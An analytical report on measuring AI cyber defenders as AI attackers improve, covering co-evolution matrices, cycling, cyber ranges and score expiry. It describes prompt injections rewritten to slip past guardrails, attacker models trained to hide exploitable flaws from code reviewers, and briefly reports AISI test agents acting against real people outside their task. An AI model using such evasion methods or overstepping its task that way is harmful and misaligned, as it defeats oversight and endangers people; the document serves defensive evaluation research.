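Repeating a run also changed the result. Three 30-round runs with the same defence and chatbot had success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every round had an independent 13% chance of success, a run would have no successes only about 1.4% of the time. The rounds probably weren't independent, since the attacker received hints based on earlier ones. A tester should therefore treat the results as three observations instead of 90.

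Separating out the defender's contribution is harder on a network, where one blocked step changes what follows. The tester would have to copy the whole cyber range at the moment of the block and let the attacker continue in the copy without a defender.

### Whether defended ranges stay difficult

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will remain useful as models improve, because better models will strengthen both sides. Their experiments don't test this, because every defended run used the same attacker model. In the comparison that comes closest, alias2-mini was far worse than Opus at attacking but matched it when blocking traffic on MHBench. A model that is better at attacking may therefore not be more successful at defending.

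A defended range can also saturate, as CTF benchmarks have, if the attacker never captures a flag. Across both papers, the testers counted all 12 defended runs on the enterprise range as wins for the attacker, and none of the 12 on the military range. The number of machines lost still distinguished the defenders on the enterprise range, but their results on the military range hardly differed.

The attacker also set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their results probably overestimate how well the defenders detect intruders. A quieter attacker might give a defender that relies on alerts little to respond to.

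Attackers have become stronger since these tests. The later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's undefended ranges, "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. To find out whether defenders have kept up, testers would need to run newer models on both sides of the same range, with enough undefended runs to measure how much harder the defenders make the attack.

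## Measuring progress when both sides change

Premise 3 contains two claims: that attackers change enough to overturn earlier results, and that they do so while people still rely on those results. Experiments that train attackers and defenders against each other can test the first claim but not the second, which depends on how fast real attackers improve.

The technical term for the problem is non-stationarity, meaning change over time in the attacks a defender meets, so that past results stop predicting later ones. An attacker generation is the set of attacker models, scaffolds and budgets in use during one period. Five things can differ between generations:

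- the base model, when a developer releases a stronger one
- the scaffold around the model
- the tools the attacker can use
- the attack budget, which grows if tokens get cheaper
- knowledge of the defence, which can spread in a day once somebody publishes a method

Rewriting an attack can change which defender does better, even when the attacker's goal stays the same. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 prompt injections by hand, keeping each attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the tool it targeted. The original injections order the agent to do something harmful immediately. The rewritten ones present the harmful step as part of an ordinary workflow and let the agent take several reasonable steps first. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against MetaSecAlign, from 14.6% to 33.3% against the guardrail PIGuard, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard,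 another guardrail. TSGuard had done better than PIGuard on the original attacks but did much worse on the rewritten ones.

### Why the latest match can't show progress

Suppose a company tests each new defender against the newest attacker, and the attack success rate stays near 50% for two years. Both sides may have improved at the same pace, or neither may have changed. Biologists call the first case the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place.

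In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, both built on the small open model Qwen3-8B. The attacker writes a complete task for an AI agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return, and puts something harmful in it. The defender then carries out the task over several steps. A larger model judges whether the defender stayed safe and whether it did the legitimate part of the work, so a defender can't do well by refusing everything. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

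To compare versions from different stages of training, Wang and colleagues had each attacker write tasks from the same 100 starting points, none of which they had used in training. The first attacker succeeded against the first defender in 55.81% of cases, and the last attacker succeeded against the last defender in 49.82%. With only 100 starting points, the six-point drop could be due to chance. The two rates are close because both sides improved a great deal and the improvements nearly cancelled out. The last attacker succeeded against the first defender in 92.59% of cases.

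### How to read the matrix

The results fit into a matrix with a row for each defender and a column for each attacker:

| | First attacker | Last attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First defender | 55.81% | 92.59% |
| Last defender | below 49.82% | 49.82% |

(The last attacker did better than the first against every defender, which is why the bottom-left rate must be below 49.82%.)

Each row shows how one defender fares as attackers change, and each column shows how successive defenders fare against one attacker. The attackers' success rate rises by 36.78 percentage points across the top row, entirely because the attacker changes, and falls by 42.77 points down the right-hand column, entirely because the defender changes. The diagonal from top left to bottom right pairs each defender with the attacker of its own time. The rate changes by 36.78 − 42.77 = −5.99 points along it, as it would for any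 pair of improvements in which the defender's was 5.99 points larger than the attacker's.

The top-right cell applies to an operator who keeps the same defender while attackers change. That operator might still quote the 55.81% measured at the start, although the actual rate is now 92.59%. The bottom-left cell shows whether the newest defender can still stop old attacks.

A fixed benchmark is a single column of this matrix. Unlike the diagonal, it can show that defenders have improved against one set of attacks, but it doesn't show how they would perform against the attacks in the next column.

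Researchers who evolve competing programs faced this problem in the 1990s. Cliff and Miller's *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995) proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation and plotting the results as a shaded grid. For defenders, this fills the half of the matrix below the diagonal. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) recounts how Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved predator and prey robots, extended the test in 1998 to the best opponents of all generations. This also fills the upper half, where old defenders meet later attackers.

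### Cycling

A defender that stops today's attacker may have forgotten how to stop an older one. Training rewards the defender only for handling current attacks, so it can lose skills that those attacks don't require. The attacker can then return to a method it dropped long ago. Researchers call this cycling, and it is a form of intransitivity that occurs over time.

Tests against the previous generation are not enough to detect it. Here is an invented matrix of attack success rates for three generations, with two possible values in two of the corners:

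| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 30% | 70% | 90% or 10% |
| D2 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| D3 | 3% or 70% | 10% | 30% |

Both sides make steady progress if the first value in each corner holds, but they cycle if the second does. The other seven cells are the same in both cases. Each new attacker raises the success rate against the existing defender from 30% to 70%, and each new defender brings it back to 30%. A tester who compares only neighbouring generations will therefore see progress in both cases. In the cycling case, however, D3 loses to A1 70% of the time, compared with 30% for D1. Attackers can reuse a published attack years later with almost no effort, so an operator who replaces D1 with D3 may be worse off.

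*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) shows a cycle of this kind in a simulated contest. Attackers that flank force the defenders to spread out, which encourages the attackers to advance in tandem, and the defenders then have to learn to focus. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that the same competitive pressure can maintain a variety of strategies or trap both sides in cycles where gains never accumulate.

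Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress: local, against current opponents; historical, against past opponents; and global, against new ones. They wrote that experiments up to then had shown no long-term global progress, and that most often similar strategies disappeared and came back in a cycle. An operator wants global progress because the attackers that matter are ones the defender hasn't faced. The matrix can show only local and historical progress unless the tester adds attackers from outside the training run.

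### Keeping past opponents

One way to prevent cycling is to keep old opponents and go on training against them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, do this by repeating four steps:

1. Run every defender so far against every attacker so far, and fill in the matrix.
2. Work out a mix of attackers and a mix of defenders from the matrix, for example an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its mix.
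3. Train a new defender against the mix of attackers, and a new attacker against the mix of defenders.
4. Add both to the matrix and start again.

An old attacker stays in the mix only while it is useful to the attacking side. In the cycling version of the invented matrix, the equilibrium gives each attacker a weight of one third, and the overall attack success rate is 36.7%. The next defender trains against all three attackers equally often, and forgetting how to stop A1 hurts it as much as failing against A3. In the other version, A3 does better than A1 and A2 against every defender, so it gets all the weight and the next defender trains against A3 alone.

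The equilibrium covers only the attackers found so far, and the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of generations. Twenty generations need 400 pairings, which would take a long time on a cyber range where a single run takes hours. A simpler approach is to train against all ancestors, but *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* warns that this gives more and more weight to beating the ancestors instead of the current generation.

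Old results can also mislead an attacker. The training method in *CODEL* alternates between searching for attacks and updating the defender. The search records how often each kind of attack has succeeded and keeps these records as the defender changes. It favours attacks that succeed and take a long time to show any effect. An attack that worked in 8 of 10 attempts against an early defender will still have a recorded success rate of 40% after ten straight failures against a later one, so the search may waste attempts on it.

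Yang and colleagues report that their training cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% on prompt-injection benchmarks. The defender also completed the user's task in 83.1% of cases under attack, compared with 60.2% for the best of nine other defences. As with any fixed benchmark, attacks outside the test set could succeed more than 4.2% of the time.

### Attackers and defenders of code

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide and find security flaws in code. The attacker gets part of a real web application, a development task, and a place where a certain kind of flaw is known to be exploitable. It writes a change to the code that completes the task and hides the flaw. The defender reads the change, as a human reviewer would, and decides whether it is safe. In 30% of cases, the attacker has to write a harmless change instead, so the defender can't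 succeed by rejecting everything.

The evaluation runs the code to decide whether an attack counts, so the attacker cannot win by fooling an AI judge. The attacker gets no credit unless its change builds, passes the application's tests, completes the task and lets a prepared exploit succeed in an isolated container. It then gets more credit the less confident the defenders are in the correct answer. But the exploits cover only certain kinds of flaw, and a manual check of 60 changes labelled harmless found two that arguably weakened the application in other ways.

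Each side has four versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, with slightly different trained weights. Training compares each version with a teammate that faced the same task and the same opponents, so the difficulty of the task and the current strength of the opponents cancel out. If two attackers score 0.68 and 0.32 on a task, the first gets a credit of +0.36 and the second gets −0.36. This method made the defender 2.3 percentage points more accurate on new applications than a method that compared results from different tasks.

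The training also replaces the weakest version at regular intervals, based on each version's results and how much it differs from its teammates. Without these replacements, 5 of 12 runs collapsed into a trivial or single strategy, compared with 1 of 12 with them.

#### A reward that rises for the wrong reason

Pahwa and colleagues warn that the defender's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving. The defender goes on learning the habits of an opponent that no longer changes, so a rising reward doesn't show whether it is learning to stop new attacks. In *AgentSafeEvo*, by contrast, the result stayed nearly flat even though both sides improved greatly.

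They therefore measured each side against fixed opponents. During training, the attacker's success rate against the starting defender rose from 19% to 37%, and the defender's balanced accuracy against the starting attacker rose from 62% to 89%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed changes the defender flags and the share of harmless ones it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. The current attacker's success rate against the current defender stayed around 14% for all 1,000 rounds.

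The full matrix is consistent with steady progress. Late attackers got past early defenders 38% of the time on average, while early attackers got past late defenders 5% of the time. The final defender also caught 94.2% of the attacks that had got past earlier versions. When Pahwa and colleagues applied the same method to a guard that screens prompts for a chatbot, the final guard let through 5.1% of attacks by the attacker from a quarter of the way through training, 6.4% by the attacker from halfway and 9.3% by the final attacker. If the two sides had been cycling, an older attacker would probably have done better than the newest. But every attacker in these runs used the same few kinds of flaw or trick, so the defender had less to forget.

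#### Noise that looks like an arms race

Random variation can look like cycling. Two defenders "cross" when each does better than the other against some attacker. Pahwa and colleagues rejected counting crossing pairs as a measure of cycling because, with 120 attempts per cell, noise alone would make about 14 of 15 pairs cross.

Ups and downs over time are just as hard to interpret. *Co-Evolving Complexity* treats oscillations in its defenders' performance as a sign of an arms race. In a separate 36-round game, Pahwa and colleagues let two models adapt only through written notes. The attacker succeeded in 2 of 6 attempts in the first third of the game, 5 of 7 in the second and 2 of 7 in the last. An attacker with a constant 45% chance of success would produce a spread at least that large in 28% of games, so the rise and fall could be chance rather than the attacker finding a trick and the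 defender learning to stop it.

### Training against fixed and adapting opponents

If changes in the attacker matter, a defender trained against an adapting attacker should do better on unfamiliar tests than one trained against a fixed attacker. Pahwa and colleagues tested this on four applications their defender had never seen, written in three programming languages absent from its training with the attacker. The defender's balanced accuracy was 59.3% before that training, when it had learned only from public examples of flaws. Training against a fixed attacker raised it to 60.8%, while training against an adapting one raised it to 64.8%.

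Against a fixed opponent, 1.5 points of the 5.5-point gain remain, although they conclude that it "vanishes". Adaptation may not explain all of the other 4 points. One attacker and one defender that adapted to each other reached only 61.4%, so most of the benefit seems to require several varied opponents as well as adaptation.

In *AgentSafeEvo*, the fixed attacker was more useful. It still wrote new tasks throughout the training, but its way of writing them didn't change. Lower figures are better in all four of these tests:

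| Test | Before training | Fixed attacker | Adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (attack success) | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| MCP Security Bench (attack success) | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| AgentDojo (attack success) | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentHarm (harm score) | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |

The fixed attacker provided nearly all of the improvement on AgentDojo, but adaptation made a large difference on AgentHarm. Part of the improvement in the last column comes from another change to the training, which gave more weight to tasks the defender completed only some of the time. Without that change, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench was 22.9%, so adaptation alone accounts for about 8 of the 13 points between the last two columns. Both papers support the claim that a defender learns something from adapting attackers that it doesn't learn from fixed ones, but the size of the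 effect depends heavily on the test.

### Whether a co-trained attacker resembles a real one

An attacker that has only faced one defender may have learned that defender's quirks. If so, the 92.59% in *AgentSafeEvo* reflects how two small models perform against each other and is weak evidence about the attackers an operator will meet.

The attacks did transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues tested their first and last attackers on four models that weren't used in training, and the last attacker did better against all four. Its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the one it trained against, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. The attacker that Pahwa and colleagues trained against their own chatbot guard improved from 12.4% to 27.8% against WildGuard, a published guard that wasn't used in training. Both attackers must have learned something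 about weaknesses that many models share. They still did best against familiar or weak opponents, and 22.5% against GPT-5 is far below 92.59%.

There is weaker evidence that the defenders' skills transfer. The code reviewer scored 87.0% on new examples from the application it had trained on, but only 64.8% on unfamiliar applications. It still beat Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model without this training, which scored 60.4% on the same applications. Against an attacker from a separate training run, the reviewer scored 62.3%. Pahwa and colleagues caution that this score can't be compared with the 59.3% from before the training, because the two figures come from different sets of examples.

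They also tested their defenders on flaws from real software. On 30 published flaws, the co-trained reviewer found 19, compared with 13 before co-training, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In another collection of 172 flaws, a larger version that can search a whole codebase found 23, compared with 10 after ordinary training on examples and 7 with no training. It still missed 87% of them. Most real flaws are accidents, so these tests measure whether the training carries over to real code, but not whether the attacker hides flaws as a human saboteur would.

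The co-trained attackers also changed in fewer ways than real ones do. Pahwa and colleagues gave their attacker the location and type of each flaw, so it could only learn to hide flaws better, not to find new ones. In both experiments, the attacker's base model never changed. The results show that further training alone can make a defender's old score badly wrong, but not how much more a new base model, better tools or a larger budget would add.

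## Why scores can be out of date at release

The second half of premise 3 is about timing. Attackers' improvement matters only to the extent that it happens while an operator still relies on the score.

### Four dates

Every score for a defender has four dates behind it:

1. The tester chooses the attacker.
2. The tester runs the defender against that attacker.
3. The developer releases the defender.
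4. An operator relies on the score for the last time.

Buyers usually see a score on the third date and treat it as new, but the attacker used to measure it dates from the first. A score is stale if it was measured against attackers weaker than those the defender now faces, and this can already be true when the defender is released.

The defended ranges in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* are a real example. The attacker in every defended run was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and the results appeared in April. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step range described earlier, the AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. The attacker in the paper was therefore no longer the strongest one in the month of publication. (Nobody defends that range, so the six extra steps don't show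 how much worse the paper's defenders would have done against Mythos Preview.)

The attacker can also be out of date by the time the test is run. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on coding with an attacker trained against an earlier set of models. Realistic tests also take time to prepare. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its newest range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If a tester picks the attacker when that work starts, it will be at least five months old before the first run.

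### What AISI's attackers could do from April to November

In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer section. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt both times, so a larger budget doesn't explain the improvement.

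Chance might explain the gap between the two checkpoints' scores. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap of at least three in either direction would occur about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test. Even if the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", the p-value there would be 0.21. Both results favor the newer checkpoint, which probably was better, but they don't establish that attackers doubled in strength within a month.

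AISI concludes, more modestly, that capability can jump without a new model release. A tester who records only the name "Claude Mythos Preview" therefore hasn't fully identified the attacker.

The evidence from the end of the year is much stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with better security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate above 73% with 95% confidence, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

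OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If the range had existed in July and a tester had used it to certify the network's protections against the newest OpenAI model, the network would have received a perfect score. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra would have breached it on every attempt.

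AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

A newer attacking model can also be cheaper and faster without having a higher success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%, but the median cost of a solution fell from $429 with the older model to $168 with the newer one, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With $200 to spend per run, an attacker would have run out of money in at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs and succeeded in at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. A defender tested only at that budget would look worse against the newer model, but with no spending limit its score might be the same against both.

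In these runs, the attacking models faced hardened machines with automated protection, but no person or model responded to alerts. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and a router error let the models reach internal services sooner than intended. These conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run network. They matter less for comparing models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same conditions.

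### Doubling times

AISI measures how fast models are improving by estimating their time horizons. It labels each of its narrow cyber tasks with the time a human expert would need, then finds the task length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time.

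The estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

If the doubling time is T months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/T) in m months. Take a defender that its developer tests two months before release, against the strongest attacker of that day, and that an operator then uses for twelve months:

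| Point in time | Months since the attacker was current | Growth at T = 8 | Growth at T = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2 | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Six months into use | 8 | 2.0-fold | 3.3-fold |
| End of use | 14 | 3.4-fold | 7.9-fold |
| End of use, if the attacker was already two months old at the test | 16 | 4.0-fold | 10.6-fold |

If the tester used the newest attacker, the difference is small on release day and grows mostly while the defender is in use. An older attacker makes the difference larger in every row. Because growth compounds, two extra months add more to the difference at the end than they would have at the start.

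The second growth column depends on a fit to few models. AISI found that its February estimate of the doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, so the 7.9 could be anywhere from 7.0 to 10.7. Most of the task lengths are expert estimates rather than times from actual attempts. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software work, so the rate isn't specific to AISI's tasks.

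Only six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token limit, so the suite can no longer measure how far the best attackers' abilities exceed its hardest tasks. AISI also warns that its curve is not a forecast.

### Why this is not a breach rate

A 7.9-fold growth in the length of task that attackers can finish doesn't mean they will break in 7.9 times as often. For a defender that loses 20% of the time, that would be a loss rate of 158%, which is impossible. The growth may also make no difference against a defender that immediately disconnects every intruder.

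What an operator needs is a slope, the amount by which a defender's losses rise each time the attacker's time horizon doubles. Suppose a defender loses 5% of attacks at the time of the test, and its log-odds of losing rise by a constant b with each doubling. These are its losses 14 months later, for three invented values of b:

| b | T = 8 months | T = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 19% |
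| 1 | 23% | 51% |

The same growth in attackers is harmless in the first row and disastrous in the last. A tester would measure b by running one defender against attackers with different time horizons, which would fill in one row of the cross-generation matrix. The defended range experiments can't be used to estimate b because they all used Opus 4.6. Changing the attacker's policy made no significant difference in the network simulation, which suggests that b can be close to zero, at least for attackers that similar.

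The slope may not be constant. On Zero Energy, a tester who had only GPT-5.6 Sol and weaker models would probably have recorded only failures and estimated a slope of zero, just before the next generation won every run. When an attack requires a chain of steps that are all beyond the attacker, improving at only some of them doesn't raise the success rate. Measuring partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, might have given some warning.

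Attackers also improve faster at some skills than at others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 small challenges. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but barely changed at evasion (51% and 52%). A set that small can't include many evasion tasks, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds more widely, a defender that relies on spotting intruders might keep its score longer than one that relies on hardening, even though a single time horizon would predict the same decline for both.

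### Attackers without the newest model

Few attackers can use the strongest model with its safeguards off, so many will turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. These models are some months behind the strongest one.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures how far open-weight models lag by finding the older closed model that performs about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February on a set of 70 narrow tasks, and got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on "The Last Ones". AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the narrow tasks. On "The Last Ones", though, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and hadn't been a leading cyber model, so the 4 to 7 month range understates V4-Pro's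 lag there.

A lower price may partly make up for a model's lower skill. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

It is unclear from newer figures whether the lag is still shrinking. Help Net Security reports that in December, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre put it at 4 to 6 months, citing AISI, and expected open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government test in which Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 and was still far behind the leading models.

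A model only a few months behind the leaders can still have a much shorter task length. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the leader's is 1.8 times that of a model 4 months behind and 2.8 times that of a model 7 months behind. If the leaders improve faster, this ratio grows even when the lag in months stays the same.

A score stays useful for longer if the operator mainly fears attackers with open models, because those models lag behind closed ones. If the tester used the best closed model, open models will match it 4 to 7 months after the test, which is 2 to 5 months after release for the defender in the example. Attackers then keep improving for the remaining 7 to 10 months of use. If the lag stays constant, their task length ends up 2.8 to 4.4 times that of the test attacker, instead of 7.9 times.

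Testers may be tempted to use an open-weight model as the attacker because such models seldom refuse. But these models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, so even on the day of the test, the score is out of date for attackers who use the best closed models.

### Whether defenders get a head start

Defenders improve too, and developers can give them new models first. If defenders always stay a few months ahead, attackers' progress may not matter.

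Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, including the 12 members of a partnership for securing important software. It expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Within weeks, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*). AISI's later count for GPT-5.5 was also 3 of 10.

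The forecast was wrong, but defenders still had a head start. A head start ends when attackers can use the capability, and a second company having it is only a step towards that. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave only vetted defenders the more permissive one. In July, the best open model AISI had tested was still at about the level of Opus 4.6 or below, so the head start over attackers limited to open models lasted at least three months. If Mythos Preview's abilities reach open models after the usual 4 to 7 months, that head start would end between August and November. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models can repeat a jump of that size.

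Attackers may also get a closed model to help them despite its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like other scores on a set of attacks, this one may not hold up once attackers start working on Astra in particular. OpenAI does place tighter restrictions on accounts it considers higher-risk, which may make it harder for attackers to practise on Astra.

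How much defenders gain from early access depends on what the model is good at. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which would favour defenders. The model had turned flaws it found in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "in a different league" at exploitation. The claim about Opus 4.6 may have been accurate, but by then it was no longer a good guide to what attackers could do with a leading model.

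Epoch AI notes that sceptics point out that the release of GPT-5.5 caused no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that better scores in attack tests don't quickly lead to breaches, but it can't show why. The safeguards may have worked, defenders may have used their time well, or attackers may have been slow to change their methods. By December, The Jakarta Post was reporting recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though it didn't name the models involved.

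Even if defenders do stay ahead, early access to a new model doesn't make last year's score valid again. An operator who keeps the old defender model benefits from the new one only where someone has used it to fix the software on the network. An operator who switches to the new model has a different defender, which the old score doesn't describe. Early access can still make networks safer, which is a good reason to provide it.

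### Dated scores

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark gives attacker models real phones, databases and other software, with no planted flaws and no suggested route. The makers of this software keep updating it, so Irregular ties each result to a snapshot, which is a timestamped record of the exact challenges, software versions, goals, starting conditions and scoring rules.

Irregular compares models only on the same software snapshot at the same time, because someone may publish one of the software's flaws between runs. If one model runs in June and another in September, the September model could then look up or recall a flaw that the June model had to discover.

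By this method, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest of the four difficulty bands, which Irregular calls Elite. Results in the other three bands match their difficulty labels less well. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Irregular has to predict difficulty before anyone has a solution, and its predictions so far seem rough, though the comparison between the two models doesn't depend on them.

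FrontierCyber tests attackers, but a tester could date a defender's score the same way, by recording the exact version, scaffold and budget of both the attacker and the defender. The record should include the budget because success rates rise with it, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* confirms, and an attacker using the same model may have a bigger budget next year.

An expiry date would tell readers when a score is too old, which they have to judge for themselves from a timestamp. The tester states how much growth in attacker capability is tolerable, as a factor g, and the score expires T × log₂(g) months after the attacker was current, where T is the doubling time in months. If the limit is one doubling, the score lasts 8 months at the slower of AISI's two rates and 4.7 at the faster. If a defender was tested two months before release, its score would stay valid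 for 6 months after release at the slower rate and 2.7 at the faster. The choice of g is a judgement until somebody has measured the slope, but if the tester states it, a buyer can at least disagree with it.

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. This cutoff is much looser than a limit of one doubling, since an analysis from January 2026 would still meet it in December 2026.

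A calendar can't anticipate sudden jumps, as AISI's own forecast for Zero Energy showed, so a score also needs retest triggers, events that end its validity early:

- a new attacker solves a range that the test attacker could not
- an open-weight model reaches the test attacker's level
- somebody publishes a way past the defender
- the developer changes the defender, even under the same name

Developers already reassess their own models as new test results arrive. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, based on test results from the previous few days. Any defender score that assumed weaker attackers was worth rechecking that day.

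A retest trigger only helps if someone can run the retest. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people outside their task, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A retest due in September might have waited weeks. If the old score had an expiry date, it would still lapse on schedule, and the operator would have to treat the defender's failure rate as unknown until the new test was done.

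## How far a test against an attacker model can be trusted

A retest against a newer attacker is worth running only if its result is more reliable than the old score, and it may not be. An attacker model can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, and a match on a realistic network costs so much that testers usually run only a few. These are serious objections to replacing fixed tests with live opponents, but testers can mitigate most of them.

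### Weak attackers make defenders look strong

An attacker model that succeeds in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats success in a capability test as a lower bound. According to Engadget, AISI likewise called its Zero Energy results minimum capabilities.

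Under-elicitation means that a test shows less than a model can do. Refusals are the simplest cause. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench runs, and if it refused as consistently in a match, any defender would win. Tight limits on time or money have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs it finished, but its median time was 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 36 hours, at least six of those successes would have counted as failures.

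Poor scaffolds are harder to notice. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) divided two simulated intrusions into nine and ten tasks and checked each one separately. Agents completed more tasks when an expert had written the plan, but they still often failed, largely because of badly formed commands, unstable software and mistakes in handling passwords. In a match, all of these failures would be credited to the defender.

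Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had similar trouble on Dante, an undefended practice network from Hack The Box with 15 machines and 27 flags. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 as a single agent ten times. The best run captured 8 flags, but eight runs ended with one flag or none because a connection dropped or a tool hung. If there had been a defender, those runs would have looked like near-perfect defences. In sessions longer than eight hours, the scaffold also began to compress its records and lost passwords the attacker had already found, so the attacker had to repeat work.

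#### Evidence that the attacker was strong enough

The most basic check is to run the attacker on an undefended network under the same time limit. But an attacker that succeeds there may still cope badly with a defence. Despite instructions to be stealthy, Opus 4.6 made 6,192 attempts to guess passwords when it attacked the enterprise range against another copy of Opus. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy, but Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that this doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports.

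The attacker should therefore also face a defence that others have already beaten. If it fails there too, its failure against a new defender is little evidence that the defender is strong. The *ACEA* run in which the attacker never beat even the minimal defence was useless for comparing defences, since a stronger one could not have done better.

An adaptive attacker should also do at least as well as the fixed attacks it could have copied. If it does worse, as some of the adapted attacks on Gemini 2.0 did, its search has probably failed.

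### What ten runs can show

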